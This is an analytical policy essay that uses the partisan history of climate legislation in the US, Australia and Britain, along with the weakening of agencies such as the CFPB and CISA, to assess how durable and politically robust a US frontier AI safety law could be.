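Climate change began as a concern of both parties. Egan and Mullin (2023) write in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* that Republicans and Democrats showed similar levels of interest when the issue first drew political attention about 30 years ago. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised action on the greenhouse effect in his 1988 campaign. In 1990 he signed a law that capped the pollution that causes acid rain and let power plants trade permits under the cap.

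Agreement that the problem mattered did not lead to a law on carbon dioxide. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the US economy. In 2003 John McCain, a Republican, and Joe Lieberman, then a Democrat, forced a vote on a modest cap on emissions. It lost 43 to 55, with six Republicans in favor and ten Democrats against. The AI bills of 2026 similarly had sponsors and opponents in both parties.

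Meanwhile, Democratic and Republican voters have moved much further apart on three questions Gallup has asked since 2001: whether climate change is happening, what causes it and whether it is a near-term threat. Democrats became more worried and Republicans less, so average opinion barely moved. In Congress, the parties' voting records on climate were already far apart by 2007.

### The bill that failed in 2010

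In 2009 two House Democrats, Henry Waxman and Ed Markey, wrote a *cap-and-trade* bill. The government would have capped most of the country's emissions and lowered the cap every year. Companies would have needed a permit for each ton they emitted and could have traded permits, so that the cuts happened where they cost least. To win votes, the sponsors agreed to give away most of the early permits. They also agreed to suspend states' own emissions caps from 2012 to 2017, so preemption was among the concessions here too.

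The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats against, so it would have failed without the Republicans. The Senate never voted on it. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, worked on a Senate version with Lieberman and the Democrat John Kerry, but he left the talks in April 2010 when Democratic leaders considered taking up immigration first. By July the leaders had given up on passing the Senate version.

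Republican opposition was only part of the explanation. Democrats were never as united on climate as they had been on the Affordable Care Act, which that unity had carried through the same Senate. Egan and Mullin note that the Senate talks dealt as much with skeptical Democrats as with Republicans, and that many of those Democrats came from states that depended on coal or heavy industry. Health care had also taken up much of the party's time, and with unemployment close to 10%, it was a bad moment to raise energy prices.

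The defeat helped turn climate into a Democratic cause. Advocacy groups concluded that they should mobilize worried voters instead of trying to persuade reluctant officeholders. Democrats were also losing seats in coal and oil regions and gaining them in districts with many educated professionals, and the party's unions and environmental groups fought each other less. Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his 2010 primary runoff with 29% of the vote. He had also disagreed with conservatives on other issues, but his loss probably discouraged other Republicans in Congress from making similar proposals.

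Climate policy became a Democratic cause partly because earlier efforts to pass it had failed. That made later efforts harder, since a Republican who might have voted for a cap on emissions in 2003 had much more to lose by doing so in 2013.

### A party-line law made of subsidies

Democrats succeeded in passing climate legislation in 2022 with ten fewer senators than they had in late 2009. The vice president broke a 50-50 tie in the Senate to pass the Inflation Reduction Act, and no Republican in either chamber voted for it. Egan and Mullin credit the party's new unity. Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state, won concessions that environmental justice groups disliked, and the party's progressives accepted them to keep his vote.

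This is good evidence that ownership can help a bill pass. A party that cares a lot about an issue will use one of its few reconciliation bills on it and discourage its members from defecting. But Democrats passed a different kind of law from the one they had wanted in 2009. Because they used reconciliation, they relied on money. The act paid companies to build wind farms and batteries but did not order anyone to stop burning coal. E&E News' *How 2023 changed the way states do climate policy* puts the clean energy programs at $369 billion.

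Republicans changed much of it three years later in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which they also passed through reconciliation. They did not treat all of the tax credits alike:

| Tax credit | After the 2025 law |
|---|---|
| New electric cars, up to $7,500 | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
| Rooftop solar, 30% of the cost | Ended on 31 December 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Only for projects that began construction by 4 July 2026 or start operating by the end of 2027 |
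| Hydrogen, up to $3 per kilogram | Only for plants that begin construction before 2028, five years earlier than before |
| New nuclear, geothermal and battery projects | Full credit if construction begins by the end of 2033, then a phase-out |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept until the end of 2032 |
| Carbon capture, up to $85 per metric ton for most projects | Kept, and raised from $60 to $85 for companies that use the carbon dioxide to extract oil |
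| Low-carbon fuels | Extended by two years, to the end of 2029 |

Congress's tax economists expected the changes to save about half a trillion dollars over ten years. This was more than the act's original estimated cost, because many of the credits had no limit and forecasts of their use had risen sharply.

The surviving credits had defenders Republicans were used to listening to. Oil companies wanted the carbon capture credit, farm states wanted the one for fuels, and many Republicans already liked nuclear power. Congress also needed savings to help pay for tax cuts, and it could raise far more by ending the credits for wind, solar and electric cars than by ending the credit for new nuclear plants, which hardly anyone was building.

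Local benefits protected wind and solar less than many people had expected. Egan and Mullin pointed out in 2023 that four solidly Republican states, Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas, had 38% of the country's clean power capacity. They thought the firms and workers there would give Republicans a reason to support clean energy. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the energy credits, but nearly all of them then voted for the law that cut the credits. Republican senators from Iowa and Alaska won extra time for projects about to start construction. This was a weak form of policy feedback, since it delayed the cuts for some projects without preventing them.

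A subsidy that lasts only three years can still achieve something, because the wind farms it helped build keep running. But if Congress bans the release of dangerous AI models and repeals the ban three years later, companies can then release the models it had blocked.

### The endangerment finding

The regulations depended on a much older law, the Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit pollution from new vehicles that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare" (quoted in Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026). In 1970 Congress did not say outright whether this included greenhouse gases. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that these gases are air pollutants under the act and told the EPA to decide, based on the science, whether they are dangerous (Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal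 of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026). In 2009 the agency concluded that six of them are. This *endangerment finding* obliged it to regulate emissions from cars and trucks and became the basis for later climate rules.

After the cap-and-trade bill failed, the finding was the main tool presidents had. President Obama set limits for power plants in 2015, but the Supreme Court blocked them before they took effect. President Trump replaced them with weaker ones, and President Biden issued his own in 2024, with the first deadlines for coal plants set for the 2030s. *GHG Standards Repeal* (Johansson, 2026) reports that the EPA published a repeal of most of Biden's standards on 17 September 2026. No existing coal plant had to meet a federal limit on carbon dioxide during these eleven years of rulemaking.

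The administration had already gone further on vehicles. On 12 February 2026 it rescinded the endangerment finding itself, along with every greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) calls this "the single largest deregulatory action in U.S. history". The agency now reads the Clean Air Act as giving it no power to set such standards, which would make it harder for a later administration to bring them back, according to Axios' *EPA abandons the foundation of greenhouse gas rules* (2026). If the courts agree with that reading, a new president would need a new act of Congress, and probably 60 senators, to restore the standards.

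More than three dozen states and localities have sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Sue EPA Over Endangerment Finding Repeal* (2026), as have environmental and health groups. By early December the federal appeals court in Washington had not decided either the vehicle case or the power plant case.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 had support from both parties. The Senate passed its version 73 to 0, and a Republican president signed the act. That consensus has kept the act in force for more than half a century, but it hasn't protected the use that matters most for the climate, because Congress never agreed on that use. An AI law could have the same weakness if both parties voted for vague language about "unacceptable risk" and left an agency to decide whether that included loss of control.

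Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies under state law for billions of dollars in climate damages. The Justice Department wants the Supreme Court to stop the lawsuit, arguing that the Clean Air Act makes the EPA, not the states, the main regulator of these emissions (Chemnick 2026, *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*). Meanwhile, the EPA denies that the act lets it regulate them. If both arguments succeeded, federal law would block the state lawsuits and put nothing in their place. An AI law that preempts state standards carries a similar risk, since a later administration could stop enforcing the federal standard while the ban on state standards stayed in force.

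### Why Republicans turned away

Researchers disagree about why Republicans became much more hostile to climate policy, and the answer affects how much the warning applies to AI.

Many blame the industries that climate policy threatens. Egan and Mullin describe fossil fuel companies working with the conservative movement for decades to spread arguments against regulation. Republican voters are also more likely to live and work in places that depend on those companies. *Climate policy conflict in the U.S. states* (Basseches, Bromley-Trujillo and colleagues, 2022) reviews the interest groups that slow state climate action, even though federal gridlock has left states room to act. This explanation fits the votes of 2009, when Democrats from coal and manufacturing districts voted against their party. It explains less well why Republicans from windy states later voted to cut wind subsidies.

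Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula think people have overlooked the effect of Democrats themselves. Republican voters take cues from their own leaders, but they may also move away from whatever Democratic leaders support. To test this, *Party Cues in the News* (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of how skeptical Americans were about climate science, by year from 1986 to 2014 and by quarter from 2001. It also used software to measure how often news coverage over the same period contained messages from each party's leaders, along with other possible causes of skepticism.

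Climate skepticism, including among Republicans, moved with messages from party leaders, especially Democrats. Merkley and Stecula also tested whether party cues could cause such a change in an experiment with 3,000 Americans, recruited through a website for small paid tasks. The results supported their account. In an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, they add that news coverage overwhelmingly exposed conservatives to climate warnings from politicians they disliked. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, they found little evidence that industry misinformation had reached the public directly.

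The evidence is only suggestive. The yearly series has just 29 points and the quarterly one 56, and a lot else happened in those years, including a deep recession. Democrats may also have talked more about the climate because Republicans were starting to block their bills, in which case the messages would partly be a result of the split. And industry could have defeated climate bills without persuading voters, by lobbying legislators or paying for their opponents' campaigns, so the study explains skepticism about science better than it explains votes in Congress.

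Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found further signs that political leaders shape these doubts. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more skeptical of climate change, but their views on evolution were no different. That suggests the doubts about climate change came from politics and not from a general distrust of scientists. The results do not settle which party's leaders had more influence. If conservatives mostly followed conservative politicians, the split might have happened even if Democrats had stayed silent.

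The third common explanation is that climate policy raises costs now, while most of its benefits arrive decades later and go partly to other countries. This helps explain why politicians everywhere struggle with it, and why Democrats could pass subsidies but not a cap that would have raised energy prices. It cannot explain why the parties moved apart, since the costs and benefits had the same timing in 1990.

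Industry opposition seems to explain best why the early climate bills failed, and party cues why that failure led to a lasting partisan split. The leading AI companies have at least as much money as the coal industry ever had, but some of them support safety law, and most have their headquarters in California. The legislators with the most to lose at home would therefore often be Democrats, so Republicans would be less likely to defend the industry automatically than they were with coal. Party cues are a closer match, because few voters have firm views on frontier AI and many could still take their position from a party. AI safety advocates who expect dangerous models within a few years could promise voters a much earlier benefit than climate advocates can, though not a more visible one.

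### Climate laws in the states

State legislatures offer many more cases to study than Congress. Renae Marshall and Matthew Burgess examined 418 state bills to cut carbon emissions that became law between 2015 and 2020 and 450 that failed. UC Santa Barbara's *Common Ground* reports that a third of the successful bills passed under Republican control, more than one would expect from the national debate.

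Republican support depended heavily on the kind of bill. Republicans tended to support bills that offered financial incentives or gave consumers and businesses more choices, such as letting customers buy power from new sources. Bills sponsored only by Democrats were more likely to restrict choices and often passed narrowly. Bills with sponsors from both parties usually passed overwhelmingly and were more common in states where the parties shared power. Wording also made some difference. Republicans would support help for poor households, but not bills that used academic language about social justice or singled out groups by race.

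Marshall and Burgess counted bills, so a small tax break for solar panels counts as much as a deadline for closing every coal plant. Citing their work, Egan and Mullin write that the most ambitious state policies received little if any Republican support. Democrats in Minnesota and Michigan passed major climate laws in 2023 although they controlled each legislature by a single vote. Quartz's *Which US state reps have the best records on climate policy* calls party control of government the main predictor of whether a climate bill passed.

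This pattern is discouraging for AI safety because mandatory testing and a power to block releases restrict what companies may do, and so resemble the climate bills that Republicans usually opposed. Funding for safety research or a testing office resembles the climate bills they supported.

North Carolina is an exception. In 2021 its Republican legislature and Democratic governor, Roy Cooper, agreed on a law to cut carbon emissions from power plants by 70% by 2030 and reach carbon neutrality by 2050. The Sierra Club refused to support it, Scientific American reported, partly because it gave the state's largest utility, Duke Energy, ownership of most new power plants. One of the group's officials wondered whether Cooper could have got a better deal by waiting. Although large majorities of both parties had voted for the 2030 target, the legislature removed it less than four years later, in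 July 2025, by overriding a new governor's veto.

### Australia's carbon price

Australia is a clearer example than the United States of a climate law passed by one party and then repealed. It also came very close to passing a bipartisan climate law.

In 2009 Australia's Labor government negotiated an emissions trading bill with Malcolm Turnbull, the leader of the conservative opposition. His party revolted, and on 1 December Tony Abbott, who opposed the deal, beat him for the leadership by one vote. The Senate rejected the bill the next day by 41 to 33. Two senators from Turnbull's party still voted for it, so the five Greens could have passed it, but they voted no because they thought it was too weak.

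The Greens did get a stronger law. After the 2010 election Labor needed their support to govern, and in 2011 the two parties passed a carbon price over the opposition's objections, by 74 to 72 in the lower house. From July 2012, large polluters paid 23 Australian dollars a ton. Labor's prime minister, Julia Gillard, had promised before the election that there would be "no carbon tax under the government I lead", and Abbott spent the next three years attacking her for breaking her word. He won the 2013 election on a promise to repeal the price, and Parliament abolished it in July 2014.

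The parts that paid people fared better than the part that charged them, as with the American health and climate laws. Abbott kept the tax cuts and pension increases that Labor had introduced to compensate households. He also tried to abolish a public bank that lends to clean energy projects, but senators from a small party refused to support him.

Perhaps the Greens should have accepted the weaker deal, but Abbott became leader by opposing it and might have campaigned to repeal it too. An agreement with an opposition leader does little good if his own party is about to remove him for making it. John Thune's talks with Democrats on AI also depend on how many Republicans would follow him.

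### Britain's broken consensus

In Britain, by contrast, the two main parties competed to look greener. David Cameron, then leader of the Conservative opposition, pressed the Labour government for a climate law as part of his effort to modernize his party's image. In 2008 the House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act by 463 to 3. The Act committed the country to cutting emissions to 80% below 1990 levels by 2050, set limits for each five-year period along the way, and created an independent committee to advise on those limits. In 2019 a Conservative government raised the target to net zero, meaning that the country would remove as much greenhouse gas as it emitted.

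Britain's Climate Change Act has lasted without any procedural protection. A simple majority in the Commons can repeal almost any British law, and Conservatives led the government for 14 years after 2010. They kept the act because enough of them supported it. A US law may survive only because its opponents lack 60 senators, so the act is stronger evidence than most American examples that consensus protects a law.

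Britain also had an easier problem than Australia. Most of Britain's coal mines had closed long before 2008, while Australia was one of the world's largest coal exporters and burned coal for most of its electricity. A weak coal industry could explain both why the British parties agreed and why their law lasted. The law also binds the government, not companies, so nobody had to pay anything when it passed.

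Those costs became easier to see as later governments turned the targets into rules about cars and home heating, and as energy prices jumped in 2022. Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives, began winning over Conservative voters by campaigning against net zero. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act. Theresa May, the former Conservative prime minister who set the net zero target, called this a "catastrophic mistake".

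The British consensus lasted 17 years, but the parties had agreed on the target when the hardest emissions cuts were decades away. Congress could reach a similar agreement on AI by requiring tests that every existing model would pass, but nobody would know how firm the agreement was until a company had to hold back a product.

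## Can opponents disable a law without repealing it?

Yes, and a president can often do it without a vote in Congress. The Clean Air Act is still in force, but the EPA has withdrawn its main climate rules under it. The Affordable Care Act also remained law when the Trump administration stopped some of the payments it provided to insurers. An AI safety law would be at least as easy to weaken, because most of its effect would depend on an agency that tests models and acts on the results. Bipartisan laws have the same weakness, so who can enforce an AI law may matter as much as how many Republicans vote for it.

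### Biden's AI order

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, a written instruction to federal agencies, is the closest the federal government has come to binding rules for frontier developers. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers (Federal Register, 2023). It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense.

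The order covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to tell the government:

- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attack;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and how they guarded them;
- how the model did in tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking software or copying itself.

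The order neither required models to pass a test nor let the government stop a release. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, less than 15 months after it was issued. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for quarterly reports but had not finished it.

Trump's own order of June 2026 asks developers to let the government examine certain models for 30 days before they share them with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this voluntary arrangement leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. The administration has also intervened in individual cases, once requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

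The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up under Biden to test frontier models, continued after the order ended. The department took "safety" out of its name in 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and has stopped publishing its research. The administration fired one director in April 2026 within days of hiring him. In July, Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, had also left.

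The administration planned in October to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that the White House could soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring the center more money and attention. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved Jay Obernolte's bill to put the center into law. That would make the center harder to abolish, but would not guarantee it a director or require it to publish its findings.

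### Which orders presidents revoke

Biden's order ended unusually quickly. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), the political scientist Sharece Thrower studied the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013, using the same survival analysis that researchers apply to laws. As she expected, presidents were more likely to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagreed with. She also found that orders lasted longer if the president who issued them was in conflict with Congress. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she attributes this to better drafting and wider agreement.

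Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, corrected errors in her data and extended them to January 2021. Presidents never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial orders. The average order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the presidential term after the one in which it was issued. A change of party in the White House raised that chance by about 4.5 percentage points, and unified government at the time of signing raised it by about 3. Orders whose results were hard to reverse, such as those that gave away land or released secrets, were 6.6 points less likely to be revoked.

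These are averages over thousands of mostly routine orders, and some of them are fragile. A single Reagan order in 1986 revoked more than 360 obsolete ones, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. Lowande and Poznansky found that many of her estimates changed size or even direction with different control variables, though the estimate for disagreement between presidents held up best. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* reports that the average yearly reversal rate was nearly the same after a change of party (7.8%) as without one (7.1%). *Between Two Fires* counts amendments as well as revocations, and finds that presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013.

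Trump revoked Biden's AI order, although by Thrower's finding it should have been somewhat safer than most because Republicans held the House when Biden signed it. The revocation immediately ended companies' continuing duty to report, leaving only the information they had already sent in.

### How a statute can stop working

Thrower considers laws and regulations more durable than executive orders. A president cannot revoke a statute, but there are slower ways to weaken one.

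An agency's new leaders can rewrite its rules. They normally have to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons, and opponents can sue. Still, the Federal Communications Commission reversed itself twice under the same law. In 2015 it required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, then dropped the requirement in 2017 and restored it in 2024.

Congress can also take back a law's funding while leaving the rest of the law in place. In their 2022 climate law, Democrats gave the IRS about $80 billion over ten years, mainly to catch people who did not pay the taxes they owed. By March 2025, Congress had taken back about half of it.

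Vacancies can stop an agency that needs a vote to act. The National Labor Relations Board has five seats and cannot decide cases with fewer than three members. In January 2025 Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox, leaving two members. Apart from brief periods when courts reinstated her, the board had no quorum until the Senate confirmed two of his nominees in December. Regional staff could still hold union elections, but a company could delay bargaining by appealing to the board, which could not rule on the appeal.

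Sometimes an agency has the staff to enforce its rules but chooses not to. In 2013 the Obama administration told federal prosecutors to leave most marijuana businesses alone in states that had legalized the drug, though the federal ban remained. Such decisions are hard to challenge in court because the Supreme Court has presumed since 1985 that judges can't review an agency's decision not to bring a case.

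Courts can weaken a law even when the administration supports it. Until June 2024, judges usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court then ended that practice, and in January 2025 an appeals court struck down the restored internet rules because it read the law differently from the agency. Judges would also decide what any vague phrase in an AI statute means.

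The last method is to do nothing and let the law go out of date. Congress has left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour since 2009, and inflation has removed about a third of its value. An AI law could weaken much faster. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. A model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 used twice the reporting threshold in Biden's order. By 2026 a developer could build its equal with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a quarter of the threshold, and would not have to report it under that order. The order told the Commerce Department to update its thresholds regularly, but an unwilling department could leave them unchanged.

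### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Democrats expected attacks of this kind when they created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010. The bureau supervises lenders and takes them to court for cheating customers. Three Republicans in each chamber voted for the act, which passed the House by 237 to 192 and the Senate by 60 to 39. Its drafters gave the bureau more protection than most agencies have:

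| Protection in the 2010 law | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| A director with a five-year term, whom the president could fire only for neglect or misconduct | The Supreme Court ended the limit on firing in 2020, by 5 to 4 |
| Money from the Federal Reserve instead of annual spending bills, up to 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for rising costs | The Supreme Court upheld this in 2024, by 7 to 2, but Congress lowered the cap to 6.5% in 2025 |
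| Specific duties, such as handling consumer complaints | A federal judge relied on them in 2025 to block mass layoffs |
| Power for state attorneys general to enforce parts of the law | Still in force |

Republicans made the cut in funding through reconciliation. The parliamentarian had ruled out an earlier version that set the cap at zero.

Trump fired the bureau's director, Rohit Chopra, in February 2025 and put his own budget director, Russell Vought, in charge. In his first months, Vought tried to dismiss 90% of the staff and refused to ask for new funding (Reiter 2026, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s curious resurgence*). The courts stopped the layoffs, and in June 2026 judges again barred the administration from firing nearly two-thirds of the workforce (Berry 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). Under a later agreement with the union, the cuts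 must wait for a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

The bureau kept most of its staff but did much less work. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, an audit published on 1 December 2026 by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, finds that the bureau closed 83% of the examinations under way and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. Since adopting its new priorities, it has begun one enforcement case, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. Almost 40% of the staff left between January 2025 and July 2026 through retirement and voluntary departures, which no court had forbidden.

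The administration then found uses for the agency it had tried to close. Reiter describes a new rule that makes it harder for immigrants to get loans. A president might similarly turn a power to block AI models against companies he disliked.

The bureau is still a partial success for the party that created it. It had won about $20 billion in refunds and other relief for consumers by early 2025, and a future president could revive it without new legislation. When a consumer agency is inactive for four years, many people lose money, some of which they may recover later, but an AI regulator inactive for that long might miss the one dangerous model it was created to stop.

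### The president's power over commissioners

Congress has often tried to protect regulators from the White House by putting several commissioners in charge, with staggered terms and limits on when a president can fire them. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limits protecting members of the Federal Trade Commission were unconstitutional, overturning a 1935 precedent. The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

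The decision formally covers only that commission, but dozens of others, including the labor board, have similar protections that now look weak. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump has also fired Democratic members of the agencies that deal with job discrimination and unsafe products. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history.

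An AI commission could hardly claim that exception. It would need to write rules for private companies, judge cases against them or sue them, and the Court treats all three as executive powers. Staggered terms would also protect the commission less than they once protected the labor board, since a new president would no longer have to wait for members' terms to end before replacing them. Congress may also find it hard to take such powers back because, as Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out, a president would probably veto a bill that reduced them.

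Congress can still make rules about how a commission decides. It could divide the seats between the parties and require four votes out of five, so that the president's three appointees would need one member from the other party. But a president could then block every decision by firing two members and leaving their seats empty. If the law allowed every release unless the commission objected, companies could then release anything.

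### Are bipartisan laws any safer?

None of these methods depends on who voted for a law. Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in November 2018 to help protect government networks, power grids and other essential systems. The bill passed both chambers without recorded opposition, and Trump signed it. In 2025 the agency lost about a third of its staff, not much less than the consumer bureau has lost, and had no Senate-confirmed director all year.

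CISA started with broad support, but one party turned against it once it was operating. Trump fired its first director in 2020 for saying that year's election was secure, and Republicans later accused the agency of helping to censor conservatives online.

The TikTok ban is an even clearer example. In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65 to ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and a version became law in April. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025. Three days later Trump took office and told the Justice Department not to enforce it. He renewed the instruction until a deal was completed a year later. Legislators from both parties had called the app a threat to national security, but few Republicans did much about the delay.

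Still, a president has more reason to disable a law that his party opposed from the start. The administration tried to close the consumer bureau almost entirely, while its June 2026 order gave CISA several new tasks. That may be because CISA's work has support in both parties, or because banks dislike their regulator and hardly anyone lobbies against protecting the power grid. Two agencies are too few to tell these explanations apart. An AI regulator would probably have CISA's national security appeal and some of the bureau's opponents.

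### Laws that are harder to disable

A law is harder to disable if someone outside the president's control can enforce it. Illinois passed a law in 2008 that requires companies to get consent before they collect face scans or fingerprints, and lets the people affected sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million in one such case. Texas had a similar law by 2009, but only its attorney general could enforce it, and none sued under it until 2022.

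Private lawsuits are less suited to catastrophic risk. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that people need a concrete injury to sue in federal court, even if Congress has given them a right to sue. A company that skips a safety test may not have injured anyone yet. But state courts are often less strict, and if a company punishes employees for reporting a danger, they have a concrete injury.

State officials can sue without having been harmed themselves. In May 2025 New York's attorney general sued the bank Capital One over its savings accounts, less than three months after the consumer bureau dropped a similar case. State attorneys general could enforce the Obernolte–Trahan draft in the same way, but they would need evidence, and few states could test a frontier model themselves.

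Congress could help by writing duties into the statute. If developers had to publish their own test results and send incident reports to the states as well as to Washington, a federal agency could not keep this information secret by declining to release it. Such duties are hard to remove. Dionne (2016) explains in *Report Stalemate* that agencies still have to send Congress many outdated reports because ending one takes a new law. To keep a fixed duty from falling behind the technology, Congress could set a minimum in the statute and let an agency raise but not lower it.

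The strongest protection may be to forbid developers from releasing a model until the agency approves it. Drug companies can't sell a new medicine without approval from the Food and Drug Administration, so staff shortages there hurt them, and since 1992 they have paid fees toward its reviews. AI developers under a similar law would also want a working agency. A president could still appoint someone who approved everything, but that person would have to sign each approval and answer for it if the model caused harm.

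Companies would fight required approval and private lawsuits harder than almost anything else in a bill, so sponsors looking for Republican votes would be tempted to drop those provisions first. They could end up with a law that has support in both parties but works only when the president wants it to.

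## Does ownership by one party turn the other party's voters against the cause?

Ownership by one party can turn the other party's voters against a cause, and AI safety is more vulnerable to this than subjects on which voters made up their minds long ago. The effect was still limited in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that 54% of Republicans still thought AI was developing too quickly two weeks after President Trump dismissed the need for guardrails. But Republicans were already much less worried than Democrats, and experiments suggest that leaders can greatly change their own voters' views on an unfamiliar policy. What Republican leaders say about a safety law probably influences Republican voters more than how much Democrats like it.

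### How voters take sides

Few people have worked out whether a government agency should test frontier models. When a pollster asks anyway, John Zaller explains in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), they draw on whatever comes to mind, much of which they have heard from politicians and commentators. People who follow politics closely hear more of these messages and are better at rejecting those from the other side. Well-informed voters in both parties therefore tend to support a policy when leaders of both parties do, and they divide more sharply than other voters when the leaders divide. Zaller found this pattern in attitudes to the Vietnam War, on which well-informed liberals and conservatives moved apart as their leaders did.

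In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used surveys that questioned the same people several times to see whether their policy views or their choice of candidate changed first. One of his cases is the 2000 presidential campaign, when George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. Voters who learned during the campaign where the candidates stood mostly changed their view of the proposal to match the candidate they already preferred, rather than switching to the candidate who agreed with them.

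Political scientists call a leader's signal about which side to take an *elite cue*. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope measured the effect of such cues in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). Trump suited their experiment because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so they could truthfully attribute either position to him. In early 2017 they asked about 1,300 Americans for their views on ten policies, such as raising the minimum wage. Some people saw only the policy, while others also read that Trump supported it. Reading that Trump supported a liberal policy made Republicans about 15 percentage points more likely to support it, on average. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him, though outside an experiment many of the less informed would never have heard the cue.

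Barber and Pope's result is about voters following their own leader, but if Democrats owned the cause, Republicans could also react against a Democratic leader. Stephen Nicholson's *Polarizing Cues* (2012) found evidence of such a reaction. In survey experiments during the 2008 campaign, he told people that Barack Obama or John McCain supported a policy. An endorsement from their own party's candidate did not persuade people, but one from the other party's candidate turned them against the policy. Party labels had less effect than politicians' names. The two studies disagree about how well leaders persuade their own side, perhaps because Trump inspires more loyalty than McCain did. If Nicholson is right, a dozen little-known Democratic sponsors would hurt an AI bill's standing among Republicans less than one famous Democrat as its public face. Merkley and Stecula's work on climate skepticism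 also supports the idea of a backlash against the other party's leaders.

An experiment delivers one message and measures opinion immediately, so it may exaggerate what happens in a real debate. Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard studied a real debate in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021). They were repeatedly surveying the same Danes when Danish parties reversed their positions on welfare benefits. The parties' voters quickly moved with them, including people who had opposed the new position.

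### When leaders fail to move opinion

Daniel Hopkins is more doubtful about the power of leaders. In *Stable Condition* (2023), he follows American attitudes to the Affordable Care Act over more than a decade. Politicians in both parties spent years trying to change how people saw the law, and most of their messages had little effect. In earlier research, he compared politicians' language with the reasons people gave, in their own words, for supporting or opposing health reform, and found that the politicians had some influence, but it was limited.

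An AI safety law could still be vulnerable to partisan attack. The parties took opposite sides on the health law while Congress was still writing it, so opinion was stable but divided. Most of Hopkins's evidence is about whether leaders can change minds after the parties have taken sides. If cues from party leaders have most of their effect early, advocates have more to lose from a party fight in 2027, when many voters are still undecided, than from one in 2035. An early split could also be hard to close.

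### When opinion pushes back against policy

Voters can also turn against a policy because the government has given them enough of it. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Christopher Wlezien found that Americans' demand for more spending tended to fall when spending rose. In his model, the change people tell a pollster they want equals their ideal level of policy minus the current level.

Suppose that on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 100 (the strictest rules), current AI policy is at 10, Democrats want it at 70, and Republicans want it at 50. The table compares the results if Congress passes a law at 60 and if no law passes but Republican voters follow their leaders and come to want policy at 20.

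| Situation | Democrats want rules that are | Republicans want rules that are |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 points stricter | 40 points stricter |
| Thermostat: a law passes at 60 | 10 points stricter | 10 points looser |
| Partisan reaction: no law passes | 60 points stricter | 10 points stricter |

In the thermostatic case, both parties' voters move the same distance in the same direction, without changing their minds about the ideal policy. In the partisan case, only Republicans move, and a speech is enough to move them. A more moderate law would satisfy voters who think the government has gone too far, but would do little for voters who object to whoever proposed it.

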